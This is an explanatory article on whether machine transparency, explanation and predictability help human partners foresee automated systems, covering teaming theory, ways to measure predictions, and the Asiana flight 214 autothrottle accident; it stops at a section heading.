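# Whether machine transparency and predictability help human partners anticipate what an AI system will do

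## What it means to foresee a machine partner's behaviour

People who share a task with a machine act on what they expect it to do next. A pilot flying on autopilot, a factory worker reaching past a robot arm and a programmer who has handed a job to a software agent all use these expectations to decide when to wait, when to step in and when to leave the machine alone. Researchers in robotics, artificial intelligence and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have tried to help people predict machines more accurately. Some make the machine's behaviour more regular, while others have it display its plans and reasons or answer questions about itself. They write about transparency, explainability, scrutability, legibility and predictability, but the meanings of these terms vary between fields.

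A machine that discloses more may be easier for people to predict, but showing this takes several steps of argument, any of which can fail.

### Why joint work depends on prediction

Much of the thinking here goes back to *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004), which starts from how people work together. It defines joint activity as an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with each other, and lists four requirements for it. The participants must agree, usually without saying so, to work together and repair misunderstandings, an agreement the article calls the Basic Compact. They must be able to predict one another and redirect one another. They must also maintain common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that let each make sense of the others' signals.

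Partners need to predict each other because each person's plan depends on what the other will do. When two people carry a sofa downstairs, the one below cannot choose where to put a foot without knowing when the one above will step. Skilled teams learn to predict each other through long experience together. Klein, Woods and colleagues note that organisations with high staff turnover use written procedures instead. People can also signal that the usual expectations no longer hold, as when a driver rushing someone to hospital switches on the emergency blinkers to warn others.

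People often guess what a colleague is thinking by asking what they would think themselves, but this seldom works with an automated system. For example, when ice on a wing makes the lift uneven, automation can compensate without any sign to the crew, who learn of the problem only as the system nears its limits. They then take over late or unprepared, and the aircraft lurches. A machine partner therefore has to act predictably and visibly, and it also has to anticipate what people will do. The article describes a tension that still holds today. A machine that adapts to its operator's working style may become harder to predict, and operators may then hesitate to adapt their own habits to it. Explicit limits on what an agent may do help somewhat, because they narrow the range of actions a person has to expect.

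The article generalises from human teams and aviation incidents rather than reporting an experiment. Its claim that people can plan their own actions only when they can accurately predict others is too strong if taken literally (elsewhere the requirement is a "reasonable level" of predictability). People do work with erratic partners, by leaving slack in their plans. How much foresight they need depends on how interdependent their work is. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, sets out a scale of interdependence on which partners may work separately and pool the results, wait for each other to finish, take turns on a task, or act at the same moment. The need for coordination rises along the scale, and presumably so does the need for prediction.

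Designers tend to reduce the requirements to three: observability, predictability and directability. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, listed only observability and directability, and counted seeing what the machine will do next as part of observability. Coactive Design, a method that Johnson and colleagues described in 2014, lists all three. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) still builds on that method for AI agents whose work continues across many sessions and several people. People benefit little from a forecast if they cannot redirect the machine, or from being able to redirect it if they have no warning.

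Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, call mutual predictability "interpredictability" and extend it to the partners' attitudes. The term is still in use. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, drew on the same theory to develop a questionnaire about how cooperative a partner seems. They tested it in three studies with 409 people. One of the eight traits it is based on is reliability, meaning that the partner is predictable and dependable. Such a questionnaire records only impressions, so someone can find a machine perfectly predictable and still be wrong about what it does next.

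### Transparency, explanation and mental models

Transparency is how far a system discloses its state, goals, reasons and expected outcomes to the person working with it. An explanation is one form of disclosure, an account of why the system did something or is about to do it. Transparency and explanations are both meant to shape the person's mental model, the understanding of the system's behaviour that they use to predict what it will do.

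Under this definition, transparency is a property of the machine and its display, so a screen that nobody reads still counts as transparent. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, instead defines transparency as the operator's awareness of what an agent is doing and intends. If transparency means awareness, then disclosing information the operator never takes in is not transparency, and the claim that transparency helps people understand the machine becomes true by definition. Bhaskara returns to the disclosure sense when warning that too much transparency information can lower an operator's performance.

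Verhagen draws a different distinction, between disclosing and clarifying. A rescue robot is transparent if it announces that it will search the kitchen, and explainable if it adds "because nobody did yet". On the broader definition, both messages count as transparency because reasons are among the things disclosed. Definitions in the literature overlap. Verhagen collected published definitions of transparency, explainability, interpretability and understandability, and found that each term had been defined at least once as how well people can understand the system.

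Designers of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, also distinguish transparency from justification. In *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019) reserve "transparency" for an honest account of how the system chose an item. A justification is a plausible description that may have no connection with the algorithm. The two look the same on the screen, but only the honest account gives the user reliable grounds for predicting the next recommendation.

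According to Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, an observer's mental model of a machine includes its beliefs, goals, capabilities and the reward it is trying to maximise. A mistake about any of these can lead the observer to expect a different plan from the one the machine computes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats interpretable behaviour in general as a way of handling this gap between what a person knows about a robot and the robot's own model or plan.

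### Scrutability

Scrutability is how far a person can examine and question a system on demand to find out why it behaves as it does. It differs from transparency, where the system provides information without being asked.

The term "scrutability" has an older history in user modelling, the study of systems that record each user's knowledge and tastes and adapt to them. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, imagines a reader called Jane whose electronic newspaper picks stories for her. Her user model lists her as liking films about Flipper the dolphin. If Jane wonders why, she should be able to look up that entry and the evidence behind it, which might be that she rated several such films highly or ordered them from an online service. Kay's main reason is to give users control. People who know that a screen has been tailored to them wonder what somebody else would see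 and whether they are missing something. Kay also cites the 1995 European directive on data protection, which gave people the right to see the data held about them in an intelligible form and to receive information about its source.

In recommender systems, the emphasis moved from letting users question the system to letting them correct it. In a 2023 lecture at Maastricht University, Tintarev lists seven purposes of explanation from a handbook chapter written with Judith Masthoff. Two of them are transparency, which means explaining how the system works, and scrutability, which means letting users tell the system it is wrong. Balog and colleagues use "scrutability" the same way, and stress that neither property implies the other. Their recommender is designed to have both. It describes a user's tastes in sentences, for example that the user dislikes adventure films unless they are thrillers.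 The user can overrule any sentence, which changes the weights the program uses to compute its suggestions.

The user profiles in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) are plain text that users can edit, for example by deleting a wrongly inferred dislike or adding a new interest. *CLEAR* (2026) gives such edits precedence over the system's inferences. Correcting a system this way is closer to directability than to foresight, although users who watch the suggestions change after an edit may well learn something about how the system behaves.

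### Predictability and legibility

Predictability is how accurately a given person can say in advance what the system will do. The same machine can be predictable to the engineer who built it and baffling to a new operator, so a figure for predictability means little without a description of who made the predictions. Researchers measure predictability by asking people to predict what the machine will do and comparing their predictions with what it does.

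Specialists in robot planning use "predictability" more narrowly. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) defines it as a person's ability to predict correctly the rest of a system's behaviour after seeing the beginning. Legibility is how quickly and surely an observer can tell the system's goal from its behaviour so far. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa first formalised the idea, for robots, in 2013. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that some planning researchers also call legibility "transparency", so a "transparent plan" may be one that makes the goal obvious through actions alone, without any verbal explanation.

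The planning literature also uses the term explicability for how closely a plan matches what the observer expected. Chakraborti and colleagues use a robot crossing a grid to show that expected behaviour is not always predictable. If several equally short routes lead to a known goal, any of them would match the observer's expectations, but the observer cannot tell which one the robot will take. Once the robot takes a first step that leaves only one short route open, the observer can predict the rest. Behaviour can also be predictable but unexpected. A robot with a protruding arm may take a longer route to avoid hitting a wall, and once it has set off, an observer may see exactly where it is going and still find the detour odd.

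### How the properties come apart

Suppose a warehouse robot chooses between two aisles by tossing a fair coin, and displays its entire program. Its method is fully transparent, but a worker who has read every line will still predict the aisle correctly only half the time. If the robot tosses the coin ten seconds early and shows the result, the worker will be right every time, because the robot has disclosed the outcome in time for the worker to use it, even though its method is the same.

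A system can also be opaque but predictable, like a lift in an old building. Nobody there has seen its controller or could say how it works, but it returns to the ground floor after every trip. Tenants who have lived there a week know this, while a visitor on a first trip cannot predict the lift at all. The tenants don't know why it returns, though, so their predictions may fail when a fire alarm puts the lift into another mode.

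Suppose an insurance company uses a software agent that truthfully answers any question about its decisions. A clerk asks why it approved particular claims and gets good answers, but never thinks to ask whether its rules change at the end of the quarter, which they do. The agent is fully scrutable only to someone who knows what to ask.

Tutor3, a web-based course from the University of Sydney, added or removed passages according to each student's answers to a short set of questions. Each changed page had a link, "How was this page adapted to you?", to an explanation that showed added text in green and removed text in red. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports a small think-aloud study in which three of the five participants needed help to find the link, even though their worksheet had told them to work out what had changed. Five people are too few to estimate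 a rate, but of the 113 students registered for an earlier version of the course, 29% explored the adaptation at all, and 27% of those, about nine students, checked what the system had included or left out.

### From disclosure to better joint work

The case for transparency as an aid to foresight can be put as four premises:

1. What the system discloses reaches the person.
2. The disclosure corrects the person's mental model.
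3. The better model yields better predictions.
4. Better predictions improve the joint work.

People can miss what a system discloses because they never open it, as with Tutor3, or because there is too much of it. Bhaskara found five studies that varied how much an agent disclosed. Information about the agent's reasoning generally improved operators' performance, but in some studies further information made it worse. Bhaskara suggests that the extra information overwhelms people. That is plausible, but one would expect overwhelmed operators to report a higher workload, and their ratings did not seem to change.

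A person may receive a message from the system without gaining a better mental model of it. The message may be a justification in Balog and colleagues' sense, with no connection to what the system computes. The person may also misread it or already know what it says. The awkward case is a person who mistakenly feels they understand the system. Verhagen's framework explicitly excludes such people and covers only users whose understanding matches the system.

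Better models do not always produce better predictions either. The coin-tossing robot is the extreme case. More ordinarily, a person may know exactly how a chess program searches for moves but be unable to run the search in their head. Chakraborti and colleagues remark that almost all the planning work they surveyed assumed perfectly rational observers, who would not have this difficulty. People may also not think to use what they know. The Tutor3 worksheet asked how a certain sentence would read if the student had given a different answer in the profile. One participant had already shown that they understood the explanation page, which contained the answer, but did not realise they could use it to predict anything.

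Finally, good predictions may not improve a team's performance. They may come too late, or concern a machine that the person cannot redirect. They also take effort. *Ten Challenges* lists signalling, monitoring and staying predictable among the demands of coordination, and forecasting a partner's behaviour leaves a person less attention for their own job. A team can also do better without predicting the machine any better, for instance because explanations persuade people to accept the advice of a machine that is usually right. A rise in team performance is therefore weak evidence that the earlier steps worked.

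In an online experiment in Verhagen's thesis, 72 people carried out simulated rescues with a robot that kept silent, announced what it was doing, also gave its reasons, or adapted its messages to the time pressure and their relevance. In general, people trusted and understood the robot more when it communicated, and explanations also made them rely on it more. But only the robot that gave reasons raised situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next) above the level with the silent robot, and only when person and robot depended heavily on each other. Situation awareness also correlated more strongly with team performance under high dependence. This is only a correlation, and situation awareness covers more than predicting the robot, but the pattern is consistent with foresight mattering most when neither partner can do the job alone.

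## How people's foresight of a machine is tested

Tests of predictability all compare people's predictions with what the machine does. They differ in what people must predict and what they can look at while predicting.

### Questions during a frozen task

Human factors researchers usually divide situation awareness into perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. Only projection involves foresight. To measure them, researchers often use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulated task at unpredictable moments, blanks the screens, and asks questions about all three kinds of awareness. Participants must answer from their mental picture of the task, and the experimenter scores their answers against those of experts who know the full situation.

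In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 systematic reviews covering 38 measurement tools and found the most evidence of validity for SAGAT. In one meta-analysis, SAGAT detected the difference researchers expected from theory in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. These figures may be too high, since studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. In the main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, people answer questions one at a time while the task continues. It detected the expected difference in only 64% of studies. People can look up the answer on a display or put off the question until they are less busy. But people at work have their displays, and someone who knows where to look may anticipate a machine's actions well and still fail a test given with blank screens.

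Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, adapted SAGAT to an AI teammate. Their 48 participants watched three ten-minute episodes of the video game Minecraft, in which a person and a software agent worked together on a house. The screen showed nothing about how the agent chose its actions in one episode, a short status phrase in another, and a small decision tree with the active branch highlighted in the third. Every two minutes the game stopped for nine questions, three on each part of situation awareness. The projection questions asked what the agent would do next, what it would do if conditions were different, and what conditions would lead it to take a desired action.

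Both displays improved understanding of the agent, but only the decision tree clearly improved projection. A single total for all nine questions would have hidden this difference. The test had weaknesses because the stops came at regular intervals, so participants could prepare for them, and each question offered only two to four answers, so participants who guessed would score between 25% and 50%.

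### Guessing a goal early

Researchers test legibility by showing observers the beginning of a machine's behaviour and recording how soon they name its goal and how often they are right. An observer might watch a video of a robot arm reaching towards one of two cups and press a button once they have decided which cup it will pick up. Speed and accuracy are hard to interpret separately, because someone who guesses immediately will be very fast and right about half the time. One remedy is to stop the video at a fixed point and compare only accuracy.

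Asking people to guess a robot arm's goal doesn't test whether they can predict how it will move. Someone who knows which cup the arm is reaching for may still not expect its elbow to swing out. Researchers can also have people work beside the robot and time how long they take to choose an action that fits its goal. This is closer to real use, but the time includes deciding what to do as well as guessing the robot's goal.

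### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Many systems have no motion to watch. A model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, for example, takes in text and returns a label. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two tests for such models. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, as first described there, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and has to say what change to the input would produce a different output.

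Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the second test into the form now generally used. The researcher edits the input, and the person predicts the model's output for the edited version. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a model is asked whether dolphins swim. It answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer yes for starfish too. If the model answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

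Forward simulation tests whether people's understanding of the model carries over to new cases. It also tests memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants had trouble retaining what they had learned from 16 examples. Counterfactual simulation relies less on memory because the original case stays in view, but it covers only cases similar to that one. Automatic edits can also produce strange text, such as one review in the experiment that read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." Hase and Bansal defend such items because the model will still produce an output for them and they want to cover all its behaviour. That is reasonable for studying a model, but less so for estimating how well people will predict its output on the reviews they actually encounter.

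Neither test directly measures faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the output. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) instead uses simulatability to measure usefulness. For example, telling people that a model nearly always answers yes could greatly help them predict its answers without showing them how it reaches those answers.

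### Ratings, trust, workload and reliance

Asking people how predictable a machine seems, or how well they understand it, is much easier than testing whether they can predict what it will do. Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between the best-known self-rating of situation awareness and scores on questions with right and wrong answers. Self-ratings seem to follow confidence and workload, and people who have just done well tend to rate their awareness higher. In one study that measured accuracy and confidence separately, self-ratings rose with confidence and fell with accuracy. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that people's ratings of explanations predicted whether they would foresee the model's output. Ratings are still the right measure of how people feel, which matters because a worker who finds a robot unpredictable may avoid it, even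 if they would score well on a test.

Trust, workload and reliance are even less direct measures of foresight. Trust is an attitude towards the machine, workload is the effort a task demands, and reliance is how far people act on the machine's output or leave it to work alone. Someone who relies on a system completely, accepting every recommendation, may be unable to predict any of them. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) therefore discusses separate metrics for workload and trust. The quantities can still affect one another. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose.

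In a second experiment by Paleja and colleagues, whether explanations appeared to help depended on the outcome measured and the participants' skill. Thirty new participants built the Minecraft house with the agent themselves. The 17 faster players, whom the researchers classed as experts, took longer when they had explanations. The 13 slower players finished sooner with the status phrase, but not with the decision tree, the only display that had clearly improved projection in the first experiment. Overall, participants rated the agent with the decision tree as more intelligent than the one that explained nothing.

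Studies of explanations also often report whether people make better decisions. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that showing people an AI system's prediction tended to improve their decisions, but found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation made a meaningful difference. This result doesn't show whether the explanations helped people anticipate what the system would do, because they could already see its prediction. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, separates predicting what a system will do from using it effectively and judging when to rely on it, and lists all three as marks of a successful explanation.

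### What a fair test requires

Even a test in which people predict a machine's behavior can give a misleading score. Hase and Bansal designed the first simulation tests that met four requirements at once.

The explained items must be different from the test items, because an explanation can give away the answer. LIME, a method that estimates how much each word or feature contributed to an output, also displays the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees the LIME explanation for a review can read off the model's label. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had tested people on the same items they explained. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) follows the rule by showing explanations only while the predictor is learning about the model. In a counterfactual test, the predictor sees the explanation for the original item and then predicts the model's output for an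 edited version.

There must also be a comparison with people who see the same examples unexplained, since examples alone teach people something about a model. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Some researchers adjust the gain in prediction accuracy for how much room for improvement the baseline left. Hase and Bansal compared each participant's predictions before and after seeing explanations. In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its output for 16 or 32 new items, studied the same examples again with explanations added, and then predicted the same new items again. The researchers slightly overstate their result when they attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, because rereading the examples might also have helped. A separate group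 that reread the examples without explanations would show how much.

The third requirement is that the test include as many items the model got wrong as items it got right. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly. Someone who knows nothing about the model but can always tell a review's true label would predict the model's output with 80% accuracy just by giving the true label each time. If the test instead uses the 20 reviews the model got wrong and 20 that it got right, the same strategy scores 50%, no better than chance. Hase and Bansal also balanced the labels, so that always answering "positive" would score 50%. In their counterfactual test, each edited item had an even chance of keeping its original output, so always answering "no change" would score 50% as well.

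Even a balanced test needs a comparison group, because people who know nothing about the model may still score above 50%. They may make the same mistakes as the model, for instance by missing the same sarcasm. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models standing in for human predictors scored above 70% on several balanced datasets, although they had received only a description of the task and the names of the possible labels. To score 70%, even a predictor that matches the model being predicted on every item that model gets right must also match 40% of its errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7).

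A balanced score is a better guide to what people have learned about the model, but it is also a poor estimate of how often they will predict it correctly in ordinary use. A person who correctly predicts the model on 70% of the items it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong would score 65% on the balanced test and 68% on ordinary items, four-fifths of which the model gets right. The judge of reviews, who simply knows films, scores 50% on the balanced test but 80% on ordinary items, and so would do better in ordinary use than the person who has learned something about the model. However, the judge's surprises would all come when the model is wrong, which is often when a surprise does the most harm.

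Finally, people must answer every item. Suppose an explanation applies to only 10 of 100 items, and people predict 9 of those correctly. If they may skip the other 90, their accuracy is 90%. If they have to guess on those and get half right, it is 54%. Letting people skip items therefore favours narrow explanations. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, deliberately count only the items for which an explanation implies an answer. Their measure, precision, is suited to testing whether people can believe what an explanation implies, but it does not measure how much of the model's behaviour people can foresee.

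### How many answers a test needs

Small gains are hard to tell from chance. Suppose one group predicts a model correctly on 60 of 100 items, and another group, which had explanations, on 66 of 100. If all the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 100) ≈ 0.068

or about 7 points. The gain of 6 points is smaller than one standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +19. The explanations may have helped a lot, done nothing or done some harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need about 1,000 independent answers per group.

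Answers are rarely independent, since some people are better at the task and some items are easier. If five people in each group gave 20 answers each, and answers from the same person correlated at 0.1, the standard error would rise to nearly 12 points. Asking the same people before and after they see explanations removes some of this noise. Even so, with about 180 to 320 answers per condition, Hase and Bansal's 95% intervals extended roughly 8 to 13 points on either side of each estimate. A test of this size can easily miss a useful gain, so "no significant improvement" is weak evidence that an explanation doesn't help.

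### When accuracy is the wrong score

With many possible actions, nearly every prediction may be wrong, though some are much closer than others. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, asked 86 people to predict four moves by a program playing a version of noughts and crosses on 36 squares. The numbers who got each move right were 10, 3, 3 and 80. With almost everyone wrong or almost everyone right, the scores could hardly reveal a difference between explanations. The researchers propose partial credit based on the program's own estimates of how good each move is:

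loss in value = value of the move the program chose − value of the move the person predicted

If the program values its chosen square at 0.60 and the square a person predicted at 0.55, the loss is 0.05. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, used this method to compare two sets of explanations in a study with 69 people and 17 predictions. They saw differences between the sets on six moves, while right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference on only one. They identified these differences by inspecting plots, so some may be due to chance.

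Partial credit can also reward predictions that are useless to a partner. If a robot values two aisles equally, a worker who predicts the wrong one has a loss of zero but may still be standing in the robot's way. Predictions of free text are also hard to score. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* points out that a reader may correctly expect a news summary to mention the Olympic opening ceremony but cannot predict the exact wording, so the researcher has to decide which features of the text count.

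Accuracy is also misleading when the important actions are rare. Suppose a warehouse vehicle brakes hard at 2 of every 100 crossings. A worker who never expects it to brake is right 98% of the time but misses both hard stops. Another worker, who expects it to brake at five crossings, including those two, is right 97% of the time but is the better forecaster for anyone walking behind the vehicle. Reporting the second worker's hits (2 of 2) separately from the false alarms (3 of 98) shows this advantage.

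People also need to know when to doubt their own predictions. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. When a well-calibrated person is 80% confident in their predictions, they are right about 80% of the time. Researchers measure calibration by asking for a confidence figure with every prediction. The table shows three imaginary workers who each get 70 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right. The last column gives the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence (as a fraction) and the result, counting 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

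| Worker | Stated confidence | Correct predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% on all 100 | 70 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 95% on all 100 | 70 | 0.27 |
| Chloe | 90% on 50, 50% on the other 50 | 45 and 25 | 0.17 |

Ben is badly overconfident. Ana and Chloe are both well calibrated, but only Chloe can tell her good predictions from her guesses, so she knows when to stop and check what the machine is about to do. Rating one's understanding as "5 out of 7" cannot reveal these differences, because a 5 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. A simpler check is to ask people at the end how many predictions they think they got right, but this would not distinguish Ana from Chloe, who would both answer 70.

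Measuring calibration also takes many answers. If someone makes 20 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 16 right, their accuracy is 10 percentage points below their confidence, but the standard error is nearly 7 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

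## Airliner automation: pilots surprised by a documented system

Airliner automation still surprises pilots, even though they have unusually good opportunities to learn how it behaves. They study its manual, practise in simulators and fly with it for thousands of hours, and a display shows them what it is doing. The automation is also deterministic, so the same settings and conditions always produce the same behaviour. Researchers call such surprises "automation surprises", and a common cause is mode confusion. The automation has several modes with different rules, and the pilot either doesn't know which mode is active or doesn't know its rules.

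### The approach to San Francisco

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, in 2014.

The trainee captain at the controls had 9,684 flying hours, but only 33.5 of them were on 777 airline flights. An instructor with more than 3,200 hours on the 777 was monitoring him, and a relief first officer was watching from a third seat. To help them, they had an autopilot, which moves the control surfaces, and an autothrottle, which moves the levers that set engine thrust.

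The aircraft was too high, so the trainee selected "flight level change", a mode in which the aircraft climbs or descends to an altitude the crew has entered. He expected a steeper descent. But less than a minute earlier he had entered 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing, and the aircraft was already below that, so the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle added thrust.

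The trainee disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Moving the levers put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD. Cox, who worked on the investigation, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that in this mode the autothrottle's motors disengage and thrust depends on where the pilot leaves the levers. Cox writes that the levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the speed fell from 169 to 109 knots, below the 137 the crew had selected.

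According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), the trainee thought the autothrottle was "always working" and would maintain the selected speed even after he had moved the levers. He also expected the wake-up feature to engage the autothrottle if the aircraft got too slow. At the landing flap setting, the wake-up threshold was 124 knots, 8 knots below the reference landing speed. But wake-up does not work in HOLD, so the autothrottle did not engage when the speed fell below 124. The instructor pushed the levers forward at about 114 knots, too late to climb away.

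### The same action in different modes

All three pilots told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to engage and maintain the approach speed. Each component had worked as designed, but the effect of an action or event depended on other settings:

| Action or event | Effect with one setting | Effect with another |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects flight level change | Aircraft descends if the entered altitude is below it | Aircraft climbs if the entered altitude is above it |
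| Speed falls below the wake-up threshold | Autothrottle adds thrust if it is fully disconnected | Nothing happens if it is connected but in HOLD |
| With the autopilot off, pilot switches off one flight director | Autothrottle returns to controlling speed if the other is also off | Autothrottle stays in HOLD if the other is on |

The trainee's first wrong prediction was understandable. Earlier in the same approach, he had used flight level change with a lower altitude entered, and the aircraft had descended.

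The second row is odder because, as Informa Markets points out, a pilot who had disconnected the autothrottle entirely would have had more protection against low speed than one who had left it connected in HOLD. The trainee had seen wake-up demonstrated in a simulator and told investigators he was "astonished" that the aircraft could do this. The demonstration did not include the exception, so he learned a rule that did not hold when he needed it.

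The third row involves the flight directors, which show each pilot where to point the nose. The crew switched each one off during the approach, but the two were never off together, because the instructor's was back on before the trainee's went off. If both had been off, even briefly, the autothrottle would have returned to maintaining 137 knots. According to NTSB slides on the accident, the 777's manuals did not mention this.

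When the mode changed, the word HOLD appeared in green in front of each pilot, and the cockpit display drew attention to the new mode for ten seconds, but nobody noticed. The word would also have meant little to a pilot who did not know the exception. It does not indicate that nothing is controlling the speed, and a pilot could even take it to mean that the autothrottle is holding the speed.

The airspeed was displayed throughout. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports the investigators' estimate that the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low airspeed, and the trainee at least 24. They attributed the delays partly to workload and fatigue, and partly to the crew's belief that the autothrottle was controlling the speed, which gave them less reason to check it. A wrong prediction can therefore go uncorrected because it makes people less likely to check. The trainee corrected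 his first mistake within seconds because the nose came up. His second mistake was to expect the autothrottle to act, and when it did nothing, there was no event to catch his attention. Nobody asked the pilots how confident they were at the time, but their failure to check suggests that they did not know how poor their prediction was.

### Earlier studies of surprised pilots

David Woods, who co-wrote *Ten Challenges*, and Nadine Sarter had already studied this kind of problem. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), they had 20 airline pilots fly a scenario in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator, with tasks chosen to test their understanding of the flight management system. The pilots handled routine tasks well. Their difficulties came mostly from losing track of the active mode and from gaps in their understanding of how the modes interact. These gaps showed up especially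 in unusual situations with little time.

Sarter and Woods then studied the Airbus A320, which has more powerful automation. In 1997 they published accounts of surprises from 167 of its pilots, and in 2000 they published a simulator study in which 18 A320 pilots flew complete flights. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. The survey accounts cannot show how often surprises happen per flight, because pilots remember striking events and forget dull ones. The simulator studies are better evidence that experienced pilots hold wrong expectations, but they don't give a rate for ordinary flying either, because the experimenters chose situations that would expose those expectations.

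This work popularized three questions about automation that Earl Wiener had reported hearing from pilots in a 1989 study of the Boeing 757: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? On flight 214, pilots could answer the first question by reading the word HOLD on the display. To answer the third, they also had to know that wake-up does not work in HOLD. A display of the current mode helps people predict what a system will do only if they have already learned what each mode does.

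Pilots seem to learn many of these rules on the job. Rosenkrans cites a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots said they had not felt fully comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown the aircraft in service for about three months. The trainee on flight 214 had been flying his aircraft type in service for three weeks.

### Were training and procedure to blame?

Boeing blamed the pilots, arguing that their actions and departures from procedure had put the autothrottle in a condition where it did not resume controlling airspeed (AIN, 2014). After the Board's findings, the company denied that the automation had contributed. In a statement quoted by The Independent, it said that all the aircraft's systems had "performed as designed" and that the 777 had made more than 55 million safe landings in 18 years.

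Much of the evidence supports Boeing. The trainee did not announce that he had selected flight level change, as the airline's procedures required, so the others had less chance of catching the mistake. At 500 feet the engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending too fast, and the crew should have abandoned the landing for those reasons alone. The day was clear and the runway was in full view, and Cox writes that the crew would have landed safely if they had set normal thrust at that point. The airline also wanted its pilots to use as much automation as possible, which left them little practice at flying without it. The Board gave the probable cause as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended deactivation of speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing.

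But these facts mostly explain why the surprise ended in a crash. Good procedure would have saved the aircraft even if all three pilots had been wrong about the autothrottle. Boeing's case is weaker on whether trained people could have predicted what the autothrottle would do. Many of the 777 pilots whom investigators interviewed did not know about the exception. FlightGlobal reports that a test pilot from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), flying the Boeing 787 with a similar autothrottle, had not understood the feature either. The head of training at a large 777 operator doubted that it was widely known. The 55 million landings do little to support Boeing's case, because a pilot can misunderstand HOLD for a whole career without meeting the situation that exposes the mistake.

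Better training would probably make the system somewhat more predictable. Cox says that Boeing's operations manual was "less than clear" about the exception and that Asiana's training slides left it out, so the system was arguably only partly documented. However, one Asiana instructor had encountered the exception several times and taught it to his students, including the trainee on flight 214. The trainee either forgot the warning or did not apply it during a rushed approach. One case can't show that better training would fail, but it does show that a pilot can be told a rule and still be unable to use it under pressure a few weeks later.

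Asiana blamed the design. According to KQED, the airline said that the autothrottle should have maintained a safe speed even in HOLD, and US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. The Board found that the automation's complexity and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training contributed to the accident, and that both simpler design and better training could reduce errors like the trainee's. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the FAA asked for improved 777 training, a special review of how the aircraft controls airspeed, and design requirements for a low-energy alert that accounts for the phase of flight. A second NTSB *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked Asiana to reinforce callouts, allow more manual flying and tell pilots to switch off both flight directors when they are not following them on a visual approach.

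Such an alert could help pilots notice that the aircraft was getting dangerously slow without helping them predict what the autothrottle would do. Redesigning the autothrottle to always protect against low speed would have made the trainee's prediction correct without him learning anything new.

### An experiment with Army pilots

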